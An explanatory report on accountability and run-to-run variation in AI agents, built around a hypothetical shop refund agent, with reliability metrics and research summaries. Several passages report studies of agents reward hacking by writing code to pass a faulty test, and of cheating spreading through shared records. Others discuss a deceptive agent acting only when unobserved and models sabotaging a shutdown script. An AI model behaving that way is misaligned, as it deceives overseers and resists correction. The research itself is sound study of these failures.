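# Accountability in work shared by people and AI agents whose outputs vary

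## What shared execution is and what accountability asks of it

Shared execution is work in which people and AI agents each carry out, approve or alter steps of one task. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that chooses and takes a series of actions to complete a task someone has set. It might look up an order, change a database, send an email or make a payment. Companies now use agents in customer service, software development and purchasing. An agent can act differently each time it receives the same request, and several people may have influenced what it did. When the result is bad, a company may struggle to establish whether anything broke its rules, and even more to establish who has to answer for it. Engineers, lawyers and regulators have proposed several remedies but disagree about which matters most.

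### The parts of an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it answers once and stops, and it keeps no memory between calls, according to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. A model cannot send an email or pay a customer itself, but it can produce a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as refunding $100 on a particular order. The harness, which is ordinary software around the model, carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model gets next.

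A run is one attempt at a task, from the instruction to the final result. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* explains that builders usually implement a run as a loop, in which the software calls the model repeatedly until the model returns a final answer, something fails, or the run reaches a maximum number of turns. A simple chatbot is not an agent by OpenAI's definition, because its model does not control the sequence of steps.

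The word "harness" originally meant armour and later the tack that ties a draught horse to a cart. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, compares the model to the horse and requires four elements of a harness: a loop, a way for the model to act on the outside world, some management of the text the model receives, and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. Anthropic uses the word in the same broad sense when it describes its coding product, Claude Code, as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

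De Macedo's last element matters a good deal for accountability. A shop that writes "never refund more than $200" in its agent's instructions relies on the model to comply. If the shop also puts a check in the harness that rejects any larger refund, the limit holds whatever the model outputs.

### How this differs from using a tool

Someone who works with a spreadsheet decides on each step, takes it and sees the result, so there is one person to ask if the total is wrong. With an agent, one person no longer does all of this. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) begins with an everyday case in software development, in which a coding agent takes on a reported problem, writes a fix and submits it under its own name, a developer reads and approves the change, and the change later fails in live use. To sort out such cases, Farrag and Saber ask, at each step, who may act, who acted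 and under which identity, who must check, who bears the consequences, and what record remains. The spreadsheet user is the answer to nearly all of these questions, but in the coding case the answers may be a team lead, a piece of software, a developer and a corporate customer, and the record may show only that somebody pressed "approve", not what that person understood.

Contracts mostly do not yet account for shared execution. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), a study of terms of service, found that the terms treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of the user's intent. They treat delegation as ordinary use, so the user owns the output and is responsible for it, however much the agent did unsupervised. The study suggests separating responsibility for starting an action, approving a plan, executing a change and deploying it.

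Authority is also unclear because people tend to state the outcome they want much more clearly than the powers they are handing over, as *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) observes. A user may be happy to let an agent gather information but expect to keep the consequential decisions. An agent's powers can change during a run, too. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a draft for the body that writes internet standards, contrasts agents with older delegated workflows, where permissions change at points set in advance. An agent may gain a permission halfway through because a person approved a request, or pass part of its authority to a second agent.

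### One refund request, three runs

In a hypothetical shop, an agent reads orders, issues refunds and emails customers. A manager must approve any refund above $200, and the agent issues the rest alone. Real systems look much like this. A developer on Shopify's forum, in *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds up to $200*, described building an agent to do almost exactly this for online shops. OpenAI lists refund approval as a suitable task for an agent and says large refunds should trigger human oversight.

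Suppose a customer tells a shop's AI agent that part of a $150 order arrived damaged and asks for money back. Given the same message about the same order three times, the agent might refund $100 on one run, refund $150 on another, and on the third pay nothing and pass the case to a member of staff. Even with the same instructions, results can vary because of how models generate text and how computers run them. In live service, the shop would normally see only one of these runs, with no sign that the others were possible.

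The payment system shows that $150 left the account. Kuehlewind and Birkholz complain that conventional logs typically stop at "payment executed", without linking the payment to the user's request or to anyone's approval.

Both refunds were below $200, so neither needed the manager's approval. Whether $150 was the right amount depends on the shop's rule for partly damaged orders. That rule might be in the agent's instructions or in a staff handbook the agent never received, or the shop might never have written such a rule.

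Those who might be accountable include the employee who wrote the instructions, the manager who chose the $200 threshold, the shop as the agent's deployer, and the provider that supplied the model or the agent. If the case went to a member of staff, that person must now decide it and will answer for the decision, though perhaps not for the delay.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ask much the same questions about an imagined company agent that emails information it should have kept private. They distinguish three ideas that people treat as one in everyday speech. Accountability is the goal of being able to determine whether the system complied with policy and assign responsibility if it did not. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for that judgement. Auditing is the work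 of reconstructing what happened, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

A bookkeeper at the shop does the auditing the week after a complaint, but auditability depends on what the shop decided months earlier that its harness would save. If the harness kept the amount of each refund but not the customer's message, the bookkeeper cannot tell from the record whether the payment matched the damage. Nian and colleagues allow for such cases by letting a check against policy return compliance, violation, or undecidable from the record.

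They conclude that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which they break down into five conditions. That claim is persuasive, but it is less certain that auditability is enough to make a system accountable. A good record includes the responsibility chain, which links an outcome back through tools and agents to the people who instructed, approved or deployed them. A complete chain for the $150 refund would identify the author of the instructions and the manager who set the threshold, but deciding which of them has to answer for the refund would also require a rule about their jobs.

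Legal liability is a separate matter that determines who pays or faces a penalty, and a contract or a court can sometimes settle it without anyone learning much about the run. *How to Count AIs* (2026) applies the ordinary American law of agency to people who make and use AI agents. Under that law, a principal (the party on whose behalf another acts) can be liable to an injured outsider for a wrongful act that the principal authorised or later ratified. Vendors' terms can assign responsibility more directly. Farrag and Saber found that the terms of Cursor, a coding tool, make the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion, while Cursor's documentation describes a product that carries out the evaluation and records it as an approval. Nothing in the documents they collected would record the user's checking. The terms settle who is responsible as between vendor and customer, but a later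 investigator could not tell whether anyone had met that responsibility.

Moral blame depends on what a person knew and could control. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a responsibility gap that arises when operators cannot fully predict a system. They no longer meet the usual conditions for responsibility, and the machine cannot bear it. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies automation, described a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for investigating harm by groups of agents, builds on work that divides Matthias's gap into four, concerning culpability, moral accountability, public accountability, and active responsibility. It also traces the gap to the older problem of "many hands", where so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.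 These distinctions matter in practice because the shop's manager may have to explain the $150 refund, having chosen the threshold, without deserving blame for it.

### Why fixed code and employees are easier

Conventional software normally does the same thing each time it is given the same input and data. If an old refund program pays out $150 by mistake, a programmer can feed it the same order, watch the error recur and find the faulty line, which has an author and usually a reviewer. Some industries require this consistency. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation regulator's requirement that flight-critical software execute deterministically, meaning the same way every time. Re-running the shop's agent on the same order, however, might produce a $100 refund, and the shop still wouldn't know why the agent refunded $150 yesterday.

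The choice of task makes accountability harder. OpenAI recommends agents for work that has resisted automation because it involves judgement, exceptions or unwieldy rules. A traditional rules engine works like a checklist, and an auditor can go through the same checklist afterwards. If nobody could write the rules down well enough to program them, an auditor will also have trouble using them to check a decision such as a refund.

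Employees vary as well. Two shop assistants might refund different sums for the same broken lamp. But employers have long experience of managing this, and *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) sorts their methods into incentives, monitoring and enforcement. A manager can ask an assistant for reasons, compare the answer with the emails, and warn or dismiss them. Knowing that the manager may ask also affects what the assistant does beforehand.

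Kolt argues that these methods transfer poorly to AI agents. Agents do not by default value money, freedom or reputation, so fines and public criticism do not deter them. Penalties also mainly address disloyalty, while many of the agents' failures come from incompetence. Monitoring is less effective when agents work faster and at greater scale than any supervisor can follow. Questioning is also weak because a model keeps no memory between calls. If the manager asks it the next day why it paid $150, it cannot recall its reasons and composes a new answer, which may still be right, from whatever text the harness supplies.

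Agents also have some advantages over employees. Kolt points out that developers can build agents to log their own activity in detail, can read the intermediate reasoning an agent produces, and can run experiments on it that nobody could run on a person. Penalties still work on the people and companies around the agent.

Farrag and Saber use the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. An employee can be that actor, but an AI agent can only contribute evidence towards the explanation. A person or an organisation must still explain and justify the conduct, answer the forum's questions and face any consequences.

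### Five views on keeping accountability clear

The proposals for dealing with this fall into five broad views.

- Agents should behave consistently before anyone trusts them with consequential work, a position that Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, bring over from safety engineering.
- Limits on what an agent is able to do matter more than predictions of what it will do, as security engineers and many builders of agent products hold, and OpenAI leans this way when it advises rating each tool by reversibility and financial impact.
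- A person should approve the actions that matter, which is common advice from companies that sell agent platforms, for instance in AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*.
- Every action should leave a record that outsiders can check, the view of Nian and colleagues and of standards engineers such as Kuehlewind and Birkholz.
- Organisations should assign responsibility to particular roles in advance, as regulators and corporate governance teams tend to argue and as Microsoft's *Identify responsibilities, risks, anti-patterns, and traceability needs* teaches people who use agents to write software.

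An organisation can adopt all five, and most adopt several. Singapore launched a governance framework for agents in January 2026. According to the digital ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), it recommends technical and non-technical measures together, combining limits on risk, human accountability, technical controls and end-user responsibility. The government revised the framework in May, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the new version adds case studies, including some on automation bias, people's tendency to accept what a machine proposes.

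One mechanism can also serve several views. AWS wants each human approval logged with the time and the reviewer's identity, so its approval gates, where an action waits for a decision, also add to the record. The shop's $200 threshold caps what the agent can pay out alone and determines when the manager gets involved.

People disagree about which of the five to rely on most, and the shop's second run shows why an organisation might need to decide. The agent was not consistent, the limit permitted the payment, and the amount was too small to need approval. If the customer or an accountant later asks about the $150, the shop can answer only from its records and its division of responsibilities.

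## Why agents without human-like intent still give varying results

If a shop assistant refunded $100 for a damaged order on Monday, $150 for an identical one on Tuesday and nothing on Wednesday, the manager would probably ask about motive, such as whether the assistant knew Tuesday's customer. An AI agent can produce the same three results without any motive, meaning a stable aim that its actions serve. Random draws, rounding differences on a busy server, a vague instruction, a changed screen or a note from another agent can each alter the outcome. Some researchers also treat the variation itself as evidence that agents' failures do not come from pursuing wrong goals, but that inference holds only in part.

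### Random draws

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every token that could come next, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The serving software then picks a token at random in proportion to those probabilities, which engineers call sampling. Suppose that when the shop's agent reaches its decision, the probabilities are 70% for a $100 refund, 20% for a $150 refund and 10% for passing the case to staff. Over many identical requests, all three results will occur in roughly those proportions, even though the agent hasn't changed.

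A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. The software divides the scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%, so the shop's 70%, 20% and 10% become about 91%, 7% and 2%. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the agent should refund $100 every time.

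Even a small chance of variation at each step adds up over a long run. An agent that took the most likely option 99% of the time at each of 100 independent choices would take it all 100 times in only 37% of runs. Many of the departures would change only the wording of an email, but some would change which tool the agent calls or how much it pays.

### Rounding at temperature zero

In practice, identical requests still produce different text at temperature zero. The best-known explanation is Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from an AI company that set out to remove the variation. It begins with how computers add. They store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. As a result, the order of a sum can change its total:

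- (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 gives 0, because 1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros and the 0.1 disappears in rounding.
- 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) gives 0.1, because the two large numbers cancel first.

The effect also occurs with less extreme numbers. Thinking Machines took eight numbers that should add up to exactly zero, added them in 10,000 shuffled orders and got 102 different totals. A language model performs a huge number of such sums for every token.

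But this does not explain why the order would differ between two identical requests. Thinking Machines found that many engineers were mostly wrong to blame the graphics chips that run models, which do thousands of calculations at once and might finish them in a different order each time. When its researchers multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on such a chip, they got exactly the same answer every time.

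The order depends instead on batch size. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch. The software splits up the long sums according to the size of the batch, because a small batch would otherwise leave much of the chip idle. A different split changes the order of addition, which slightly changes the rounding and therefore the scores. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, so their traffic can slightly change the scores for the shop's request even though none of their text enters it.

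The change is usually too small to matter because the leading token is well ahead, but it matters when two tokens are nearly tied. Thinking Machines sent Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives the physicist's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The company then replaced the calculations with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 completions matched.

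Besides batch size, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, checked what happens when a server processes a long prompt in pieces or reuses work saved from an earlier request. They tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two common serving programs. Most of those modes reproduced the scores exactly with one small Llama model, but all four configurations produced mismatches in every category of test with a small Gemma model. A mismatch in scores need not change any token, but a company that switches on a "deterministic" mode cannot assume that it has removed this cause of variation. Qin and colleagues built a server that passed all 5,488 of their comparisons, though it was somewhat slower than the ordinary modes.

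For the shop, this means a refund could in principle depend on how busy its provider's servers were, which nobody at the shop could observe or control.

### How one token changes a run

A chatbot's choice of "New York City" over "Queens" is trivial, but an agent's early choices can change its outcome. The agent's harness feeds each result back to the model, so an early difference becomes part of the input to every later step. The shop's agent may estimate the damage and refund $100 if it opens the customer's photographs first, or find the full price and refund $150 if it opens the order first.

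Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much agents' results vary between runs, using 60,000 runs on a set of 500 real software faults. They combined three open models with two harnesses and repeated the whole set ten times at each of two temperatures. Runs on the same fault often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and led to different repair strategies. The share of faults an agent fixed differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst repetitions. Setting the temperature to zero never reduced the spread between repetitions, and increased it for some combinations. It also lowered one model's average success from 31.4% to 20.4%, so builders have a reason to keep some randomness.

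An agent's score on a single task can vary much more between runs than its average over 500 tasks. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on commercial office software, one model scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third. Scores varied most on complex tasks that crossed several applications, where an agent has more opportunities to act differently from one run to the next.

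Agents' results vary more on some tasks than on others. *ContractBench* (2026) covered 25 models and found identical results on all three runs for 86.6% of 733 model-task pairs. Most of the variation came from eight tasks in which timing matters, such as renewing a login while a service limits the number of requests. An organisation therefore cannot apply a general figure for agent variability to its own work.

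In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, ten times each, with simulated tools that always returned the same answer to the same call. The agents mostly used the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1, but the details they entered into those tools were less consistent, at 0.69. When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps in 60% of cases.

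Yagubyan concluded that the differences in detail were harmless because they did not predict whether the agent completed the task. Many were trivial, such as "Alice" versus "alice" in a search that ignores capitals. That conclusion does not apply to refunds. Two runs that both read the order, issue a refund and send an email count as identical when only the sequence of tools is compared, but they may refund different amounts.

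### Instructions, surroundings and plans

Even exact arithmetic would not make an agent consistent if its instructions allowed several readings or its surroundings changed. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) points out that runs can diverge without any randomness in the model if a tool returns something slightly different. The most useful attempt to separate these causes is *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026), which studied agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, clicks and typing. One agent built on GPT-5 completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten.

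In a first test, three smaller open models ran with their randomness removed, using temperature zero and calculations that do not depend on batch size. The share of tasks completed on all three runs rose for two of the models, from 12.5% to 18.0% and from 15.2% to 20.5%, but fell for the third, from 22.2% to 16.6%. All three models still completed some tasks on one run and failed them on another. The screen, the timing and other conditions outside the model could still vary between runs.

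For the other causes they used stronger models. The table gives the share of tasks that each completed on all three runs.

| Setting | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the screen | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Clearer instructions and a plan from earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
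| Original task, with retries and specific feedback | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

Screen changes unrelated to the task made Claude significantly less reliable. Clearer instructions helped all three models (Claude, GPT-5 and Kimi). Because an agent may choose a sturdy method on one run and a fragile one on the next, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also gave the agents a plan based on what had gone well and badly in earlier runs. The plans helped GPT-5 and Kimi but made Claude worse, possibly because the software that drew them up missed changes Claude had made through code.

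These figures rank the causes only roughly. The test of randomness used different models from the other tests, and the researchers used the scripts that marked the tasks to help write the clearer instructions. Those instructions also raised the agents' average success, so some of the gain is in ability rather than consistency. Still, the pattern agrees with Yagubyan, who found that deliberately vague requests reduced agreement in the details of tool calls from 0.72 to 0.52, a larger effect than the choice of model.

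If the shop has no written rule for partly damaged orders, refunds of $100 and $150 may both be reasonable readings of "refund the customer fairly". Staff could write one, which would probably narrow the range of refunds more than changing the model's temperature would.

### Influence from other agents

When several agents share a workspace, each one reads text that the previous one left there. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how far this can change behaviour. Reward hacking means getting a passing mark by exploiting a flaw in the marking. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six commercial models, and registered each design in advance. About four-fifths of the agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

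Each agent received a programming problem with a wrong answer in one of its tests, so every correct program failed that test. Agents were told not to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test cases, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. They could respond honestly by handing in correct code that failed or by reporting the fault. They cheated if they wrote code that produced the wrong answer to pass the test.

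Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced most of that difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which explained that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when given that sentence, and agents in teams without it cheated in 4 of 68.

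When the record showed a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who then saw one in the record also cheated. In another experiment, a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the cheating rate from 96% to 68%.

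Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A warning from an honest agent worked well if it came early. When agents could see an unlabelled cheat, 20% cheated after a warning, but 82% did so when the cheat had already been accepted in the record.

The results are limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The habit did not always last, as all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites other work in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

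Vaid offers two explanations that are simpler than peer pressure, and both may be true. The label may work as a statement of what the rules allow in practice, and the record supplies working code for an otherwise impossible test. Neither explanation requires an agent to care what its teammates think. The models and the rule against cheating stayed the same while the shared record changed, so anyone investigating an agent's conduct would also need to know what it had read. If the shop's agent could see that colleagues had recently refunded $150 for similar damage, that might explain the payment better than anything in its own instructions.

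### Splitting error into bias and variance

All of these causes can make an agent's results vary, but an agent can also be wrong in the same way every time. Statisticians separate the two with a formula:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the agent's average result and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance between each result and the agent's own average.

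Suppose the right refund for an order is $100. Over five runs, Agent A refunds $100, $100, $100, $150 and $50. Its average is $100, so its bias is 0. Two of the results are $50 away from the average, so the variance is (2,500 + 2,500) ÷ 5, or 1,000. Agent B refunds $120 every time. Its bias is 20, its squared bias is 400, and its variance is 0.

By this formula, Agent A has the larger error, although it is right three times out of five and Agent B is never right. In plain dollars, both miss by $20 on average. Agent A's errors cancel out in the shop's accounts, because it pays one customer too much and another too little, and its total for the five orders is exactly right at $500. Agent B overspends by $100, which a bookkeeper might notice within a month.

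Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) applied a version of this split to language models in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They asked whether capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. Agent A would score 1 and Agent B 0.

The experiments used multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, software repair tasks, and questions about AI safety, such as whether a model would accept being switched off. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family. The experiments generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so part of the variance there reflects changes in the input.

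On every task, the share of error from variance rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared a model's longer and shorter attempts at a single question. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced variance, as the theory predicts, but an agent often cannot average actions that take effect in the world, such as issuing a refund.

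Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But if developers mistakenly reward the wrong goal in training, the researchers expect consistent error to dominate as models improve.

### What variation shows about intent

Part of this inference is sound. An agent with a stable aim of enriching customers at the shop's expense should overpay regularly. Agent A underpays as often as it overpays, which makes both that aim and the opposite one unlikely. When Hägele and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it gave a different response on nearly every attempt. A model with a settled wish to survive would normally respond more consistently.

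The share of an agent's error that comes from variance is a poor measure of intent in general. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), the blogger RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, but the total error is tiny, and the model could pursue some goal very effectively. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's co-authors, replied that this would still be a better situation, because any wrong goal would not stay the same across copies of the model or over time. He also clarified that the measure does not cover how consistent a model is when it succeeds. RobertM's point therefore stands for any aim that shows in an agent's successes. Another reply on behalf of the study acknowledged that "coherence" was a confusing word and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply.

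Sohl-Dickstein also argued that a deceptive AI with a hidden goal would show up as bias, because it would consistently achieve an outcome its makers did not want. That is true if it acts on the goal every time, but an agent might overpay only when it found no sign that anyone was checking. A tester who did not record that condition would see $100 on some runs and $150 on others and attribute the difference to variance, even though the agent was following a fixed policy.

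The measurements also have problems. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the link between variance and longer reasoning may come from the questions. A long chain of argument can make more answers seem plausible than a short one can, whichever model produces it. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* objects that one number covers several kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. The experiments on computer-use agents support that objection, since vague instructions and random sampling both produce variance but need different fixes.

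A more damaging criticism comes from Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, who analysed the study's own data again. On a multiple-choice question, they showed, the measure is approximately

(1 − share of answers that match the model's most common answer) ÷ (1 − share of answers that are correct)

If a model answers correctly eight times out of nine, its most common answer is the correct one, so the two parts are equal and the model scores 1, the maximum. If it gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine, it scores only 0.125. A model can therefore appear more incoherent because it has become more accurate. Graham and colleagues tried four other measures, such as how often two answers to the same question differ. On the hardest general-knowledge questions, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of three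 open model families. This undermines the suggestion that larger models become less consistent but leaves open the finding about longer reasoning.

The original study, which Hägele and colleagues did in summer 2025, also used much weaker models than agents run on now. Graham and colleagues more recently put 175 questions to 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including the recent Claude Fable 5, and asked each model every question 20 times. They chose questions with one clear reading and an answer that either mattered a good deal or was obvious. All 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. The test covered single answers, mostly with extended reasoning switched off, so it does not show that the same models stay consistent over a long run with tools.

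Newer evidence also suggests that some failures are systematic. *MortarBench* (2026), which tests agents on mortgage applications, posed each question with two different sets of documents. When a model erred on the first set, an error on the second was 3.0 times as likely for a Mistral model, 6.8 times for GPT-5.5 and 10.7 times for a Gemini model. *MortarBench* attributes the great majority of errors to false beliefs that the models hold consistently. That may go too far, because a hard question would make errors more likely on both sets even if a model were guessing. But *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports a similar pattern in questions that differ only in the values filled in. Failures were concentrated on a few values and recurred when the researchers repeated the questions. In the expense task from *SaaS-Bench*, one model scored 0.10 on all three runs.

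Consistent failure does not establish intent either. Agent B may refund $120 because someone typed the wrong percentage into its instructions. Even behaviour that looks purposeful can have an ordinary explanation. Graham and colleagues describe an experiment in which models appeared to act out of self-preservation when they sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished their work. Other researchers later found that most of the resistance disappeared when the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task.

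Bias and variance are more useful for finding a fault than for judging a motive. An error that recurs suggests a wrong rule, a gap in the model's knowledge or a mistake in its training, which someone can look for and correct. An error that comes and goes may have no single faulty line, so the shop has to reduce the variation or limit the damage. A single overpayment could be either kind of error. To find out which, the shop would have to run the same order many times under the same conditions, including whatever the agent had read from its colleagues.

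## The view that agents should be made consistent before they are trusted

Some researchers think repeated testing should decide whether an agent goes into service. They want evidence that the agent gives the same result for the same case, and that its failures stay within known limits, before anyone lets it spend money or change records alone. A shop, for example, can run the same damaged order through its agent many times before launch, when a wrong refund costs nothing.

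### The case from safety engineering

Supporters of this view take the certification of aircraft and nuclear plants as their model. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The US nuclear regulator sets response times that a reactor's computers must meet, and railway standards require signalling to behave predictably so that two trains never get conflicting routes. A good average does not satisfy rules like these, because a system that usually responds in time can still fail when it matters. Rabanser and colleagues argue that these industries arrived at similar requirements, including repeatable behaviour and limits on the severity of failures. They suggest that organisations set similar thresholds for agents to meet before leaving a test environment. Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security*, a response to a request for information,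 adds that agents behave inconsistently even when nobody is attacking them.

This view is attractive for accountability because people have to face some of the hard questions early. A manager who has seen the agent's error rate before launch can answer for having accepted it.

How strict the threshold should be depends on supervision. In *New Paper*, a plain-language summary of the research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan set a lower threshold for tools whose output a person reviews, such as coding assistants. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but they would not let it act alone. For unsupervised work with high stakes, they think unpredictable errors stop mattering only at an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach that level.

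Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with aviation. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. To calculate it, they must know what counts as a failure and what demands and conditions the system will face. Nobody can yet specify these for a general-purpose agent, which may encounter any web page, tool or instruction. Rabanser and colleagues therefore offer their metrics as a first way of measuring reliability that falls well short of certification. The refund agent is an easier case than most, because the shop can define a wrong refund and estimate from past orders what customers will ask for.

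### Measuring reliability

Rabanser and colleagues use twelve metrics, which they group into four dimensions:

- Consistency is whether repeated runs under the same conditions give the same result, by a similar path and at a similar cost. An inconsistent agent might use three tool calls for a request on one run and 47 on the next.
- Robustness is whether the agent still succeeds when a tool fails, data arrives in a different format or the user rephrases the request.
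- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong.
- Safety, in a narrow sense, is how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm results.

They average the first three into an overall score but keep safety separate, because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%.

The main measure of consistency looks only at whether each run succeeds:

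outcome consistency = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. The formula comes from the variance of a success-or-failure result, p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when half the runs succeed. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². A task therefore scores 1 when every run ends the same way and 0 when the runs split evenly.

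Suppose the refund agent pays the right amount on four of five runs, so p is 0.8. Its consistency on that task is (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36. If each run has an 80% chance of success, the chance of five successes in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.2⁵, which is over 99.9%. A developer who reports the best of five attempts would get a much better impression of this agent than a customer who needs every refund to be right.

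Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report the chance of succeeding on all k runs, written pass^k. This chance falls quickly as k rises. On an early set of customer-service tests, GPT-4o succeeded on 60% of single attempts, but its pass^8 score was 25%.

Five runs may not distinguish a reliable agent from an unreliable one. An agent that is right 95% of the time would get exactly four out of five in about 20% of such tests, and one that is right half the time would do so in about 16%. The average over tasks can also mislead. An agent could score 0.36 by succeeding on four of five runs of every task, or by being perfectly consistent on 36% of tasks and succeeding half the time on the others. The shop would handle these two agents differently, so it needs the results for each kind of order as well as the average.

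### What repeated runs have found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, involving web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. The researchers also reworded each task five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were. Another AI model judged whether the agents had broken any rules.

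Over those two years, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and very small ones on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for every model. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to solve a task and so can vary more between runs. Larger models generally did better on calibration (how well stated confidence matches the actual success rate), robustness and safety.

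Agents tended to take the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. The order varied less in Yagubyan's office tasks, perhaps because the simulated tools always behaved the same way. Most agents in the Princeton study coped well with failing tools, but rewording a task markedly lowered several models' success on GAIA. Newer models estimated their overall success rate more accurately but were not noticeably better at identifying which GAIA tasks they had got wrong. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, the mistake that should worry the shop most.

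The study covers only two benchmarks, with one harness each, and only 26 customer-service tasks. *New Paper* gives consistency scores of 30% to 75%, but that range comes from an earlier draft, and the researchers have since corrected an error in how the draft described the calculation.

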